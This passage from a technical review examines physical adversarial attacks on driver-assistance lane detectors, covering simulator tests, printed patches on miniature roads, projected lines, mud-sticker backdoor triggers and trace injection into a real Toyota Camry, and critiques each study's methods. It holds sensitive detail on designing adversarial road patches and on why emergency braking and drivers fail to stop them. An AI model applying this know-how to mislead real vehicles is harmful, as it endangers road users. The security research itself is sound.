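The different starting positions also changed the attack less than they did in replay, where the car began only 6 to 7 m from the patch. In the simulator, the car had at least 50 m of clean road, or 1.7 s at 65 mph, before it reached the patch. The average paths show that it first steered back toward the lane center, so the 18 approaches had become more alike by the time the patch took effect and the car swerved left.

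The success times can't run from the start of the drive, because 0.97 s is too short to cover that distance and reach the patch. They presumably start when the patch begins to take effect, so they are hard to compare exactly with the replay times. At the maximum steering rate, the bicycle-model formula gives 0.79 s for the highway deviation and 0.91 s for the local road. The simulated cars took about 1.2 and 1.5 times as long.

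The obstacles stood close to the car's lane. A RAV4 centered in the highway lane reaches the line after moving 0.735 m sideways, so the barrier must have been only a few centimeters beyond the line. Many real highways have a shoulder there. If the deviation grew with the cube of time, as in the formula, the car was moving sideways at about 2.4 m/s on impact. If the deviation had kept growing this way, a 1.2 m shoulder would have delayed the collision by a little over a third of a second, to about 1.3 s.

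On the local road, a RAV4 that has moved 0.55 m is about 27 cm over the line. It hit the truck because the truck nearly filled its own narrow lane and arrived at that moment. An attacker on a public road could make a car cross the line but would have to wait for a truck. The driver also has slightly more time on the local road, so the fastest drivers in the experiment by Paula and colleagues, who began to steer after 1.18 s, might have started to react before the crash.

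Sato and colleagues also ran both scenarios without an attack. The car never hit anything, and its average maximum deviation was at most 0.018 m. This figure must refer to drives that began near the lane center, since the outermost starting positions were much further from the center than that. These control runs rule out the possibility that openpilot would have hit the barrier without the attack. But when Sato and Chen replayed real recordings with other lane detectors, they measured average attack-free deviations of about 0.2 m, roughly ten times as large. Part of the difference comes from the detectors and from uneven human driving, but the simulated road was probably also much easier than a real one.

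### Painted lines in CARLA

CARLA, another open-source simulator, uses the Unreal game engine. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019) painted black lines on CARLA's roads and let neural networks drive over them. Later that year, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) added a better search for attack patterns.

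Both studies attacked end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images into steering, gas and brake commands without a separate lane detector. One model learned by imitating human driving in CARLA, and the other by trial and error. The researchers concentrated on the imitation model, which drove better on unfamiliar roads. Along with each camera image, this model received the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".

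CARLA 0.8.2 did not let users add new kinds of objects to a scene, so the researchers changed its source code to lay a flat canvas of 200 by 200 pixels across the road at selected places. The canvas loaded an image from a server while the simulator ran, so they could test a new pattern without rebuilding the map. Transparent parts of the image left the road visible. They ran CARLA with a fixed time step at 10 frames a second, half openpilot's rate, and a typical drive lasted 60 to 100 frames. They chose scenarios in which the models drove with minimal infractions when there were no lines.

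The search for a pattern was slow because every attempt needed a complete drive of 20 to 40 s. For two lines with independent positions and angles, a grid search would have needed 12,960 drives per scenario. Boloor and colleagues estimate that this would take 45 days, but at their own figure of 20 to 40 s per drive it would take three to six. They instead used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries the pattern with the greatest expected improvement. Each search began with 400 random patterns and continued with 600 chosen this way.

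The result depended heavily on which quantity the search maximized. Boloor and colleagues compared three: the sum of steering angles in the attacker's direction, the distance between the car's path and its attack-free path, and the absolute difference in steering from the attack-free drive. The table shows the share of the 600 chosen drives in which the car did not stay safely in its lane.

| Quantity maximized | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
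|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 82% | 1% | 28% |
| Distance from the attack-free path | 35% | 76% | 43% |
| Absolute difference in steering | 99.8% | 77% | 100% |

When the search scored attack patterns by the sum of steering angles, attacks rarely succeeded on straight roads. The imitation model had learned to recover from displaced positions, so after an attack pushed the car aside, the model steered back and the opposite angles canceled out in the sum. The sum therefore didn't distinguish successful patterns from failed ones. When the search used the absolute difference instead, 77% of the drives on the same straight road went wrong. A low success rate in a simulator can thus result from a poor search as well as from a robust driving model.

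The search favored patterns similar to those that had already worked, so many later drives were variants of a successful attack, and these percentages do not measure the chance that a painted line makes a car crash. Right turns were still the most dangerous. With the absolute difference, 95% of the chosen drives there ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on the straight road and none in the left turn.

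Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a different route at a three-way junction, which was much harder. They counted an attempt as a success only if the car followed the attacker's route without an infraction. The success rate was highest, at 25.9%, when they tried to make a car that should turn right go straight. They made such a car turn left in 1.4% of attempts, and never made a car that should go straight turn left.

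To find out why the lines worked, the researchers traced the network's strongest activations back to the image. In an ordinary right turn, the network mainly followed the double yellow line and steered right, at +0.58 on CARLA's scale. With two black lines on the road, it responded mainly to those lines and steered slightly left, at −0.18. The activations resembled those of an ordinary left turn, in which the network responded strongly to the curb. Boloor and colleagues suspect that the network treated the painted lines as a curb, although similar activations do not prove this.

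A result on these models does not directly apply to a lane detector such as the one in openpilot 0.7.0, which receives no turn commands and passes its output to a separate controller. It may be more relevant to recent versions of openpilot, whose driving models no longer use lane lines. But comma.ai trains those models on real driving data, while CARLA's networks learned to drive only in a simulator.

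Zhang and colleagues' tests are closer to lane centering because they ran openpilot itself in closed-loop simulations. They edited the 3D scenes to add shadows, reflections or tire marks, changing one factor at a time and testing each at five levels of severity. openpilot and LMDrive, a driving system based on a vision-language model, made wrong decisions that led to accidents. No attacker had optimized these disturbances, so they are a useful baseline for attack tests. A patch should cause more failures than a shadow of similar size and contrast.

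### Which of these simulators still work

LG suspended active development of LGSVL, by then called SVL Simulator, on January 1, 2022. It told the Autoware Foundation (2022), which supports open-source self-driving software, that its engineers had to focus on areas more important to its business. The simulator's source code remains available, but the last release, 2021.3, needs an LG cloud service to download roads and vehicles and to start a simulation. LG promised only a reasonable effort to keep this service running until the end of June 2022 and did not release the service's code. Researchers have begun to build a local replacement for the service, *SORA SVL*.

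Repeating the barrier and truck tests therefore requires restoring an old simulator and an old version of openpilot. Moving the patch to another simulator would be a new experiment, because a different renderer needs a new color mapping and a different physics engine may turn the car at a different rate.

CARLA is still under development. CARLA's release 0.9.16 (2025) added a tool that exports scenes, including their surface textures, to other simulators, which could help researchers check whether a patch works under two renderers. CARLA's *release 0.9.16 pre* (2025) introduced a trial connection to Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that turns simulator output into more realistic video.

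comma.ai has changed simulators too. An older documentation page, *openpilot in simulator*, describes a bridge to CARLA that used low image quality by default because CARLA needed so much computing power. That setting may be good enough to check that openpilot can follow a road, but it could blur the stains of a patch. Later instructions for openpilot add a bridge to MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator that, according to MetaDrive's documentation, runs at up to 1,500 frames a second on an ordinary PC. comma.ai also uses MetaDrive for an automated test in which the complete openpilot software has to drive a set track.

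This test shows whether a software change has broken basic driving. To test a patch attack, researchers would also have to check how finely MetaDrive renders the road surface and whether the current driving model behaves normally on the rendered road.

### Simulators that generate camera images

Game engine images look different from real video, and a detector trained on real roads may react to the difference. Several platforms from 2025 and 2026 instead use neural networks to generate realistic camera images in response to the car's movement.

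*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform in which MetaDrive computes the positions of the car and the surrounding traffic. An image generator produces the next camera images from the previous frame and from the lane markings and nearby objects, projected into each camera's view. The driving model being tested plans a path from these images, and MetaDrive moves the car along it. The adversary is another vehicle. The software first records a normal drive, then selects the other vehicle's path from 32 candidates, favoring plausible, smooth paths that lead to an early collision.

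This design would need major changes to test a road patch. The camera loop runs at 2 frames a second, so a car at 65 mph would travel 14.5 m between images. The highway attack in LGSVL takes 0.97 s, which would span about two frames instead of 19. The generator also draws lane markings from a map that contains no stains, and it has no input for a patch's location.

Image quality scores do not measure whether such a generator could reproduce a patch. Geng and colleagues report a Fréchet Inception Distance of 12.92 with 10 generation steps, against 14.32 and 15.65 for two earlier generators. This score compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. A generator could score well while moving a stain by 20 cm or smoothing it away, because roads without that stain are also realistic.

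Larger companies have built faster or more flexible systems. Waymo (2026) presents a world model that generates driving scenes and lets users control the car's actions, lay out the scene and describe it in words. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that generates camera images in real time as the tested driving model acts. NVIDIA argues that such models can produce views far from the recorded route, such as after a turn the original car never made, whereas simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene are limited to its surroundings. Attack tests need these distant views less than tests of whole journeys do, because a car can leave its lane by moving less than a meter sideways.

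comma.ai uses generated images to train openpilot. The method of Goff and colleagues, with its warping simulator and its world model, shipped in openpilot 0.10. According to the company's notes on *openpilot 0.11*, that version's driving model was the first robotics agent to complete all its training in a learned simulator. The notes on *openpilot 0.10.3* mention a restriction that would also affect attack tests. Simulated drives in the world model have to begin without any disturbance, whereas the warping simulator could start with the car already off course. Researchers who wanted to repeat the 18 starting positions in such a world model would first have to steer the car to each of them.

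The painted-road attacks described above all used game-engine simulators, and it is not clear whether anyone has tested a road-surface attack on a lane detector in an image-generating platform. A workable test might have the generator produce the clean road and separate software paste the patch into each frame with the correct perspective, as in motion-model replay. The patch's stains would stay where the attacker put them, as long as the software never passed the altered frames back to the generator.

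## Printed patches on miniature roads and small robot cars

In replay and simulation, the patch is a digital image, so neither shows whether a printer can reproduce the pattern and a camera can pick it up. Sato and colleagues tested this on a 1:12-scale paper road.

They printed a high-resolution overhead image of a real road on ledger-size sheets and joined the sheets into a long, straight road. They printed the patch the same way, on an ordinary office laser printer. The lane was 30 cm wide, representing a 3.6 m highway lane, and the patch was 40 by 100 cm, representing 4.8 by 12 m. An EON, the dashcam device that ran openpilot at the time, stood on a tripod in front of the patch, where it would sit in a Toyota RAV4 at this scale. Two studio lights lit the scene.

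The device could not drive anywhere, so the researchers recorded the steering angle that openpilot output. With the printed patch, the angle was 24.5° to the left, compared with 23.4° to the left from the patch's digital design for the frame with the same camera position. Without the patch, it was 0.9° to the right.

The 1.1° difference is about as small as this setup can measure. When Sato and colleagues later measured the same patch from the same camera position under different light, openpilot requested 25.6°, which also differed by 1.1° from the earlier measurement.

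This is an open-loop test because the camera is fixed, even though the patch is physical. At 65 mph, a real car moves 1.45 m between frames, so its camera views the patch from a new position each time. The tripod camera kept sending the same view, and because the detector reuses numbers from the previous frame, its output could settle. The test shows that the printed patch bends the detected lane in that view, but not that it would keep doing so as the car turned. In replay, 12 m patches pushed the car out of its lane in only 66% of scenarios, so a large steering request in one view does not guarantee a lane departure.

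Because steering changes are capped, the steering wheel would need about 0.94 s of continuous turning to reach the requested 23.4°. This gives the attacker some room for error. If poor printing reduced the requested angle to 20°, the wheel would still turn just as fast for the first 0.8 s.

### From intended gray to photographed gray

Sato and colleagues corrected the grays of the printed patch with a color mapping, as they did in the simulator. Here they measured it by printing gray levels and photographing them with the target device. If gray level $p$ in the file appears as $m(p)$ in the camera image, and the attack needs gray level $g$ there, the file must contain

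$$p = m^{-1}(g).$$

Suppose a printed value of 80 appears as 100 in the camera image, and a printed value of 100 appears as 120. The attacker then prints 80 wherever the design calls for 100.

The patch contains only grays, so a single curve is enough. A colored patch would need a mapping for combinations of red, green and blue, with many more samples. Even with a perfect curve, the attacker cannot print a gray outside the range of the printer and paper. If the design includes a gray darker than the printer's black, the printed patch loses some contrast.

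The mapping also applies only to the printer, surface, light and camera that the attacker used to measure it. Sato and colleagues expect an attacker to repeat the measurement on the target road. Measuring there is harder than in a laboratory because the light changes during the day and the patch gets dirty. The paper road was also an easy background because it had the same paper and toner as the patch. On a real road, the patch would lie on asphalt, which may reflect light differently.

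The mapping corrects pixel brightness but not image sharpness. To allow for blurry camera images, Sato and colleagues blurred the patch while optimizing it, so that the attack would not depend on fine details.

### Twelve lighting levels

Sato and colleagues then tested the same printed patch under 12 lighting conditions. They switched the studio lights and the ceiling light on or off, opened or closed the window blinds, and measured the light with a phone app. The table shows five of the 12 conditions.

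| Lighting | Illuminance | Requested steering |
|---|---|---|
| All lights on, blinds open | 1,210 lux | 24.5° left |
| Studio lights partly on, ceiling light on, blinds open | 883 lux | 23.9° left |
| Ceiling light and window only | 252 lux | 24.4° left |
| Window only | 160 lux | 20.7° left |
| All lights off, blinds closed | 15 lux | 20.2° left |

In the ten brightest conditions, the steering angle stayed between 23.9° and 24.5°, although the light varied almost fivefold. Sato and colleagues suspect that the camera's automatic exposure helped the attack. When the light doubles, the camera roughly halves its exposure time, and the image stays about the same. Brightness in the image then depends mainly on how much light each surface reflects, so the patch keeps its contrast, just as lane lines do. Only the two darkest images looked clearly different, and they also had the smallest steering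 angles.

Automatic exposure can compensate only for changes that affect the whole scene. Sato and colleagues give reference values of 111,000 lux for bright sunlight and about 20,000 lux for shade under a clear sky. If a tree shades half of a patch, the sunny half receives more than five times as much light, and no single exposure can make both halves look as designed. The researchers lit the paper road from one side in some conditions, which barely changed the result, but the ceiling light and the window were also lighting it.

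The brightest condition, 1,210 lux, corresponds to midday under an overcast sky. Direct sunlight is about 90 times as bright. A camera can compensate with a shorter exposure, but sunlight also casts hard shadows and produces glare. The series provides little evidence about night driving either, because none of the lamps imitated headlights.

### Forty-five camera positions

In another series, at 471 lux, Sato and colleagues moved the camera to 45 positions. They combined five distances, equivalent to 5 to 9 m from the patch, with nine sideways positions from nearly the left edge of the lane to nearly the right. openpilot requested between 23.2° and 26.1° to the left. (The text of the paper gives a range of 23.4° to 26.0°, but its table contains slightly lower and higher values.)

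The positions on the left provide the strongest evidence. A car near the left edge of its lane should steer right, back toward the center, but with the patch in view openpilot output steering angles of 24.4° to 25.5° to the left. For positions on the right, some of the leftward steering could be an ordinary correction, which can't be subtracted because Sato and colleagues report no clean-road angles for the individual positions.

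The results were weakest close to the patch and to the right of the center. Sato and colleagues expected this because they designed the patch for a car that starts in the center, 7 m away, and has moved left by the time it is 5 m away.

These positions cover only a small part of an attack. A car at 65 mph drives from 9 m to 5 m in 0.14 s, or about three frames, while a successful attack in replay took about 0.9 s, in which the car would travel 26 m. The car would also turn by about 5.5° by the time it reached the lane line, according to the bicycle model at the maximum steering rate, and by then it would be on or past the patch. Sato and colleagues also filmed the detected lanes bending as they moved the device freely, but they report no steering angles for these videos.

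### What a scale of 1:12 preserves

An ideal camera can't distinguish the paper road from a real one. If a point on the road lies a distance $Z$ ahead and $X$ to the side of a camera with focal length $f$ mounted at height $H$, it appears in the image at

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y = f\,\frac{H}{Z}.$$

Dividing $X$, $Z$ and $H$ by 12 leaves both values unchanged, so the paper road preserves the viewing angles, the perspective and the number of pixels each stain covers.

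The camera's position must be precise, however. A windshield camera 1.2 m above a real road corresponds to one 10 cm above the paper. If the camera sits 5 mm too high, the lane looks about 5% narrower. A sideways error of 1 cm corresponds to 12 cm on a real road.

A real lens also has to focus, and the lens does not shrink with the road. For an aperture of diameter $A$ and a lens focused at distance $Z_f$, a point at distance $Z$ is blurred over an angle of approximately

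$$\beta \approx A\left|\frac{1}{Z}-\frac{1}{Z_f}\right|.$$

When a camera's focus distance and its distance to an object are both 12 times shorter, the blur is 12 times larger. A camera focused on the near edge of the paper patch, 58 cm away, will therefore show the far edge, a meter beyond it, less sharply than on a real road. This probably makes the miniature test harder for the attacker.

The test was easier than real driving because the camera stood still on a tripod, so its images had no motion blur. At 65 mph, a car moves about 15 cm during a 5 ms exposure, which smears the pattern along the road. Blur matters most in the dark conditions, where a camera in a moving car would need a longer exposure and record much more of it. The 20.2° result at 15 lux may therefore be too optimistic.

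Printing is also easier in miniature. A stain 1 mm wide on the paper represents one 12 mm wide on the road, and an office printer can reproduce much finer details than that. A full-size patch needs large-format printing and has to lie flat on rough asphalt under traffic. It may also shine, because a camera 1.2 m above the road sees a patch 7 m away at only about 10°, and many surfaces reflect strongly at such shallow angles, especially when wet. The viewing angle is the same on the paper road, but toner on paper reflects differently from asphalt, and studio lights differ from a low sun.

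Scaling also changes the forces on a moving vehicle. A robot car on a 1:12 road would have to drive at 2.4 m/s for its camera view to change as quickly as that of a real car at 65 mph. If it made the same swerve at 1:12 scale in the same time, its sideways acceleration would be 12 times smaller, about 0.6 m/s² instead of 7.2. Gravity would be unchanged, so its tires would have more than enough grip. A robot that completes the swerve therefore doesn't show that a real car could.

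### Moving the camera without steering it

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) adds a moving camera. Magnets pulled a Comma 3X, a later openpilot device, along a miniature road 1.65 m long. A lamp shone through two openings in a canopy and cast two parallel strips of light on the road. These strips were "negative shadows", the study's term for bright areas surrounded by shade.

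openpilot treated the strips as lane boundaries and moved away from the real markings, toward the opposing lane. The brighter the strips were, the earlier along the road this happened. The device ran openpilot 0.9.5, much newer than the 0.7.0 in the 1:12 test, so false markings can still mislead a later version, at least on a miniature road.

The moving camera gave the detector a changing sequence of frames. But the magnets, not openpilot, controlled where the device went, so this was still an open-loop test. If openpilot had been steering, the device might have moved closer to the strips and followed them, or moved to a position from which they no longer looked like a lane.

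### Projected lane lines and a driving robot

Small robot cars allow closed-loop tests, in which the car's steering changes what its camera sees next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used the JetRacer, which steers its front wheels like a car, and the Yahboom X3, whose special wheels let it move in any direction. All the published measurements come from the Yahboom, which doesn't turn the way a car does.

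The robot steers with a neural network and a simple controller, and has no lane detector. The network predicts a single target point on the road from the lower half of each camera image, and the controller turns the robot toward that point. The researchers had trained the network on images from their own track.

Each run lasted 13 s. In the attack runs, the robot drove normally for 5 s and was then under attack for 8 s. The only attack outside the robot's software used a projector to cast false lane lines on the track at the point the robot reached after 5 s. The researchers ran each attack 10 times and also did 10 runs without an attack. They defined steering deviation as the absolute difference between the steering command and the average command in the attack-free runs, on the robot's own scale.

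| Attack | Where it enters | Steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.018 | – |
| Projected lane lines | On the track | 0.274 | +4% |
| Pixel changes, one step | Software, before the network | 0.272 | −21% |
| Pixel changes, repeated steps | Software, before the network | 0.419 | −69% |
| Added image noise | Software, before the network | 0.196 | −1% |
| Artificial road image | Software, before the network | 0.342 | −1% |
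| Replaced steering target | Software, after the network | 0.723 | 0% |
| Delayed frames | Software | 0.067 | −75% |
| Dropped frames | Software | 0.083 | −75% |

Only the tests with projected lines provide evidence about road markings. The software attacks assume that someone has already broken into the robot's computer, and an attacker with that much access could take over the steering directly. Their effects also have other causes. The repeated pixel changes, for example, took so much computing time that the robot processed far fewer frames. The lower frame rate alone probably explains little of the robot's deviation, because delaying or dropping frames cut the frame rate even more but barely affected the steering.

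The effect of the projected lines is clearly larger than the ordinary variation. The study reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.226 to 0.322, which is too narrow. Ten runs with the reported standard deviation of 0.125 give an interval of about 0.18 to 0.36, but even the lower end of that range is ten times the deviation without an attack.

The researchers did not measure the robot's path, so we can't tell whether it left its lane. In three attack-free frames that they print from a log, the steering command is about 0.29, so a deviation of 0.274 is roughly as large as an ordinary steering command. The deviation is also an absolute difference, which ignores direction, so a robot that wobbles left and right can score as high as one that steadily follows the false lines off the track.

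The average may also include frames in which the projection was no longer in the robot's view. At the stated speed of 1 to 2 m/s, the robot would cover 8 to 16 m during the attack phase, farther than a single projector is likely to reach. A camera above the track could record the robot's path and show when it was near the lines.

### Mud stickers on a robot's road

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) did measure whether a robot left its lane. It tested a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants by tampering with a detector's training data. The detector works normally until it sees a trigger, in this case mud-like spots. The researchers planted the backdoor in LaneATT, one of the detectors in Sato and Chen's replay tests. They then let LaneATT steer a JetBot, a small open-source robot, along a straight indoor road at 1 km/h.

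The researchers placed A4-sized, mud-patterned stickers at random positions on the road or dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens. They ran each combination of trigger and camera setup 20 times, for 180 runs in total. The table shows how often the robot left its lane.

| Camera and lighting | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, about 100 lux | 5% | 95% | 85% |
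| Camera tilted down 30°, about 100 lux | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, about 1,000 lux | 10% | 90% | 75% |

This closed-loop test used a printed marking, a real camera and a moving vehicle, and the clean runs show that the robot could normally stay in its lane. But all three conditions used the backdoored detector. Without runs over the same stickers using an untampered detector, it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the backdoor and how much from large stains on a small road.

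An untampered LaneATT detector can also fail on a JetBot. When Zhang and colleagues used one to steer the robot at 0.2 m/s, the robot completed 80% of runs on a normal road but only 22.5% when disturbances such as shadows and reflections hid parts of the lane boundaries.

The robot's simple controller may have made the problem worse. Every half second, it chose between turning left, driving straight and turning right, depending on whether the detected lane center lay in the left 40%, the middle 20% or the right 40% of the image. The rule as printed turns the robot away from the lane center, presumably because of a mistake in the description. A small detection error near a border between zones can trigger a turn, while a larger error within the middle zone has no effect. openpilot instead adjusts its steering gradually and caps each change. A JetBot's failure rate therefore can't be taken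 as the failure rate of a car with the same detector.

### Donkey Cars and their simulator

The Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car, comes with a simulator that models it, so researchers can test the same driving network on the real car and in simulation. *Two is Better Than One*, a study of simulator-based testing (2023), cites a comparison in which three lane-keeping networks produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles on the real car and in the simulator.

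A simulator that matches a physical car in normal driving may not match it under attack. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) tested both with damaged images and with adversarial examples, which are images optimized to mislead a network. Damaged images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in the simulator, but the physical car resisted adversarial examples better. A simulator can therefore overstate the effect of an optimized attack and understate the effect of ordinary disturbances, which could bias a comparison between a patch and a shadow in the patch's favor.

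*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a Donkey Car to test an attack that adapts to the victim's movements. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the vehicle, watches the victim through a rear camera and changes the displayed pattern when the victim doesn't turn as intended. In CARLA, the attack led the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. A printed road patch can't adapt, so its designer has to anticipate the victim's path, as Sato and colleagues did with motion-model replay.

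### Traffic cones on a closed road

Researchers can also test an attack on photographs of full-size objects on a real road, without letting a detector drive. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* tested a backdoor in LaneATT this way, using traffic cones as the trigger. The researchers placed two types of cones in four closed-road environments and collected 100 images by day and night. The backdoor was meant to shift the detected lane lines 60 pixels sideways, and the attack success rate was 57%. The rate fell to between 45% and 49% when the researchers digitally added rain, blur or an obstruction to the images, and it was 62% on a separate set of 50 photographs with real mud.

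These images capture real light, real objects and a full-size road, which the miniature tests lack. But nobody measured how a car would have moved. The 57% is a share of lane-line points, not of images.

Such a score can be well above zero even when an attack fails. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* used the same type of score in its digital tests, where many weak triggers scored close to 53% across several detectors and conditions. This suggests that about half of the points counted as successes regardless of the trigger. The minimum depends on the dataset, and very small mud triggers scored only 32% in the cone study's own digital tests. To interpret the 57%, readers would need the score for the same road scenes without the cones.

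## Injecting attack outputs into a real car and testing its other safety functions

A small robot car has no emergency braking or collision warning, so Sato and colleagues used a real Toyota Camry to test whether an attack still works on a car that has both. They could not use a real patch because openpilot has a minimum speed of 28 mph and they had no private track. Instead, they used trace injection, feeding the car lane detector output recorded during an attack in a simulator.

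### From the simulator to the car

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers run the attack in the simulator at the speed of the planned real drive, and record the lane detector's output for every frame.
2. They change openpilot's source code so that it can use this recording in place of the live output.
3. On the real road, the driver brings the car up to speed and engages openpilot.
4. The recording starts. openpilot's controller receives the false lane lines 20 times a second and calculates the steering from them.
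5. The car carries out the steering commands, while its factory safety functions continue to work with their own sensors.

Trace injection tests only what comes after the lane detector, from the controller to the tires and the other safety functions. Sato and colleagues argue that their miniature-road test had already covered the printed patch, the camera and the lane detector. But that test used a fixed camera and a different patch, so the two experiments together do not test one complete attack.

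The recording also doesn't change with the real car's position. Suppose that after one second the simulated car had drifted 50 cm, but the heavier real car has drifted only 30 cm. A real camera would have a different view of the patch, and the detected lane might bend more or less than it did in the simulation. The recording continues with the lane lines for a car 50 cm off course. The controller still receives the real car's speed and steering angle, so part of the loop is closed, but perception is open-loop.

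### Ten drives past cardboard boxes

Sato and colleagues chose a dead-end road with a double yellow line, where drivers go only to turn around. They put cardboard boxes just outside the lane to stand in for a barrier or an oncoming vehicle. The 2019 Camry traveled at about 28 mph. openpilot provided the lane centering, lane departure warning and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Toyota's own system provided the forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

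The car hit the boxes in all 10 drives with the attack, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in the 10 drives without the attack. All 20 drives took place on one road at one speed.

None of the four other functions prevented a collision:

- **Lane departure warning** stayed silent because it used the same lane detector output as the steering. According to the false lane lines, the car was not leaving its lane.
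- **Adaptive cruise control** did nothing because there was no vehicle ahead to follow.
- **Forward collision warning** sounded in five of the 10 drives, on average 0.46 s before the impact.
- **Automatic emergency braking** never visibly acted. After checking the manual, Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota tuned it to brake only when a collision is extremely likely, to avoid sudden stops for no reason.

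The low speed made this attack slower than the ones in the simulator. The bicycle-model formula gives a minimum of 1.4 s for a car at 28 mph to move 0.735 m sideways, compared with 0.78 s at 65 mph. Sato and colleagues do not report how long the Camry took from the start of the recording to the impact, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack met their 2.5 s limit.

### Were the boxes a fair test of the brakes?

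The average warning came 0.46 s before impact, which was too late for emergency braking to prevent a collision. At 28 mph, the car covers 5.8 m in that time, but needs about 8 m to stop even with full braking on dry asphalt. If the brakes had engaged fully at the warning, the car would still have hit the boxes at about 15 mph, though the crash would have been much less severe.

The warnings came late partly because the boxes stood beside the lane. A car that braked for every object beside its lane would be impossible to drive, and the boxes became obstacles only once the car had turned toward them. The same is true of a roadside barrier, so the test was realistic in this respect.

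The cardboard is a bigger problem because Toyota's system combines a camera with radar, and cardboard reflects radar much more weakly than a truck or a steel guardrail does. Sato and colleagues point out that crash tests use similar setups. But professional test targets, although also soft, are usually built to look like a car to both camera and radar. The five warnings show that the Camry detected the boxes at least some of the time, though perhaps later than it would have detected a truck.

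Driving the Camry straight at the boxes without an attack would have been a simple and useful control. If the car had braked, the late, angled approach would be the likely reason it failed to brake under attack. If it had not braked, the experiment would provide little evidence about how the brakes respond to real obstacles.

Sato and colleagues also say their result is consistent with a reported 60% failure rate for automatic braking in popular cars. The news story they cite for this figure is about braking for pedestrians, which is a different task from braking for a barrier or a truck.

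### Adding brakes and a driver to the simulation

Simulators can test the same safety functions hundreds of times and include a driver who intervenes. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) connected openpilot 0.9.7 to the MetaDrive simulator. The car traveled at 50 mph and approached a slower vehicle in six scenarios, including one in which that vehicle braked suddenly. The researchers ran each scenario 10 times from each of two starting distances, making 120 runs for each type of attack.

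The researchers altered the driving model's live output instead of putting a patch image into the simulator. Trace injection also acts on the model's output, but replaces it. In the lane attack, they changed the curvature of the model's planned path while the car crossed the patch area. The change corresponded to up to 10° of steering, less than half of what the printed patch on the miniature road caused. In the distance attack, they made the vehicle ahead appear 10 to 38 m farther away than it was. A third attack combined the two.

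They then added three kinds of intervention:

- **A simulated driver** braked or steered 2.5 s after a warning or another sign of danger.
- **Command limits** blocked unsafe commands, such as acceleration above 2 m/s² or braking harder than 3.5 m/s². They imitated the checks in comma.ai's panda, the interface between openpilot and the car.
- **Automatic braking** responded to the time left before the car would hit the vehicle ahead. In one version it used the same distance estimate as openpilot, which the distance attack falsified. In the other, it had an independent sensor.

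Without any of these, every attack run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

| Intervention | Lane attack | Distance attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 48% | 40% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 46% | 45% | 38% |
| Braking, shared distance estimate | 40% | 19% | 26% |
| Braking, independent sensor | 41% | 100% | 42% |
| Driver, limits and braking, shared estimate | 47% | 51% | 50% |
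| Driver, limits and braking, independent sensor | 53% | 100% | 52% |

An independent sensor helped greatly against the distance attack but hardly at all against the lane attack, which did not alter the distance estimate. Even with the best combination, 47% of the lane attacks ended in an accident.

Chen and colleagues explain that braking prevented some lane departures because the car was speeding toward the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes before the car had left its lane. This protection would disappear on an open road because the braking rule considers only the vehicle ahead, and the dirty road patch targets cars with at least 5 to 9 s of clear road in front of them.

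The simulated brakes also seem to have engaged earlier than the Camry's would. They engaged when the time to collision fell below the car's speed divided by 3.8 m/s². For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 28 mph, that is 3.3 s, or 41 m away. The Camry did not even sound a warning until it was about 6 m from the boxes.

The command limits did not help against the lane attack either. Such limits slow a swerve, but they still allow any steering command within the permitted range, even one based on a false lane. With the driver, the limits and the shared-estimate brakes all active, reducing the road's friction by 75% cut the share of prevented lane-attack accidents from 47% to 18%.

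Against the combined attack, the driver prevented 69% of accidents when acting alone but only about half when the other interventions were also active. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the automatic brakes, which had priority over the driver and could override a steering correction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prevention rate was lowest, at 38%, when they added only the command limits, without automatic braking.

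openpilot also drove poorly in this simulator without an attack. It crashed in 12 of 120 runs, 10 of them in the scenario with sudden braking, and in one scenario it came within 7 cm of a lane line. Some of the accidents in the attack runs might therefore have happened anyway.

### Why one simulated driver prevented half the accidents and another none

Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks with faster and slower drivers and no other interventions.

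| Driver's reaction time | Lane-attack accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 78% |
| 1.5 s | 56% |
| 2.0 s | 58% |
| 2.5 s | 48% |
| 3.0 s | 53% |
| 3.5 s | 40% |

With 120 runs per reaction time, the rises of a few percentage points at 2.0 and 3.0 s are probably due to chance. The large gain comes from reacting within one second.

An earlier study, *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022), found that a simulated driver with a 2.5 s reaction time did not help at all against steering attacks. The study ran openpilot 0.8.9 in CARLA at 60 mph, with an attacker who had broken into the car's software and changed the steering, gas and brake commands directly. The driver noticed abnormal commands within 10 ms and acted 2.5 s later.

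This driver prevented 83% of the hazards from unwanted acceleration, which took 3.3 s on average to develop, but none of the hazards from steering attacks alone, which developed in 1.1 to 1.6 s on average. When the attacker kept all commands within openpilot's normal limits, the driver noticed almost nothing and prevented only one hazard across all attack types.

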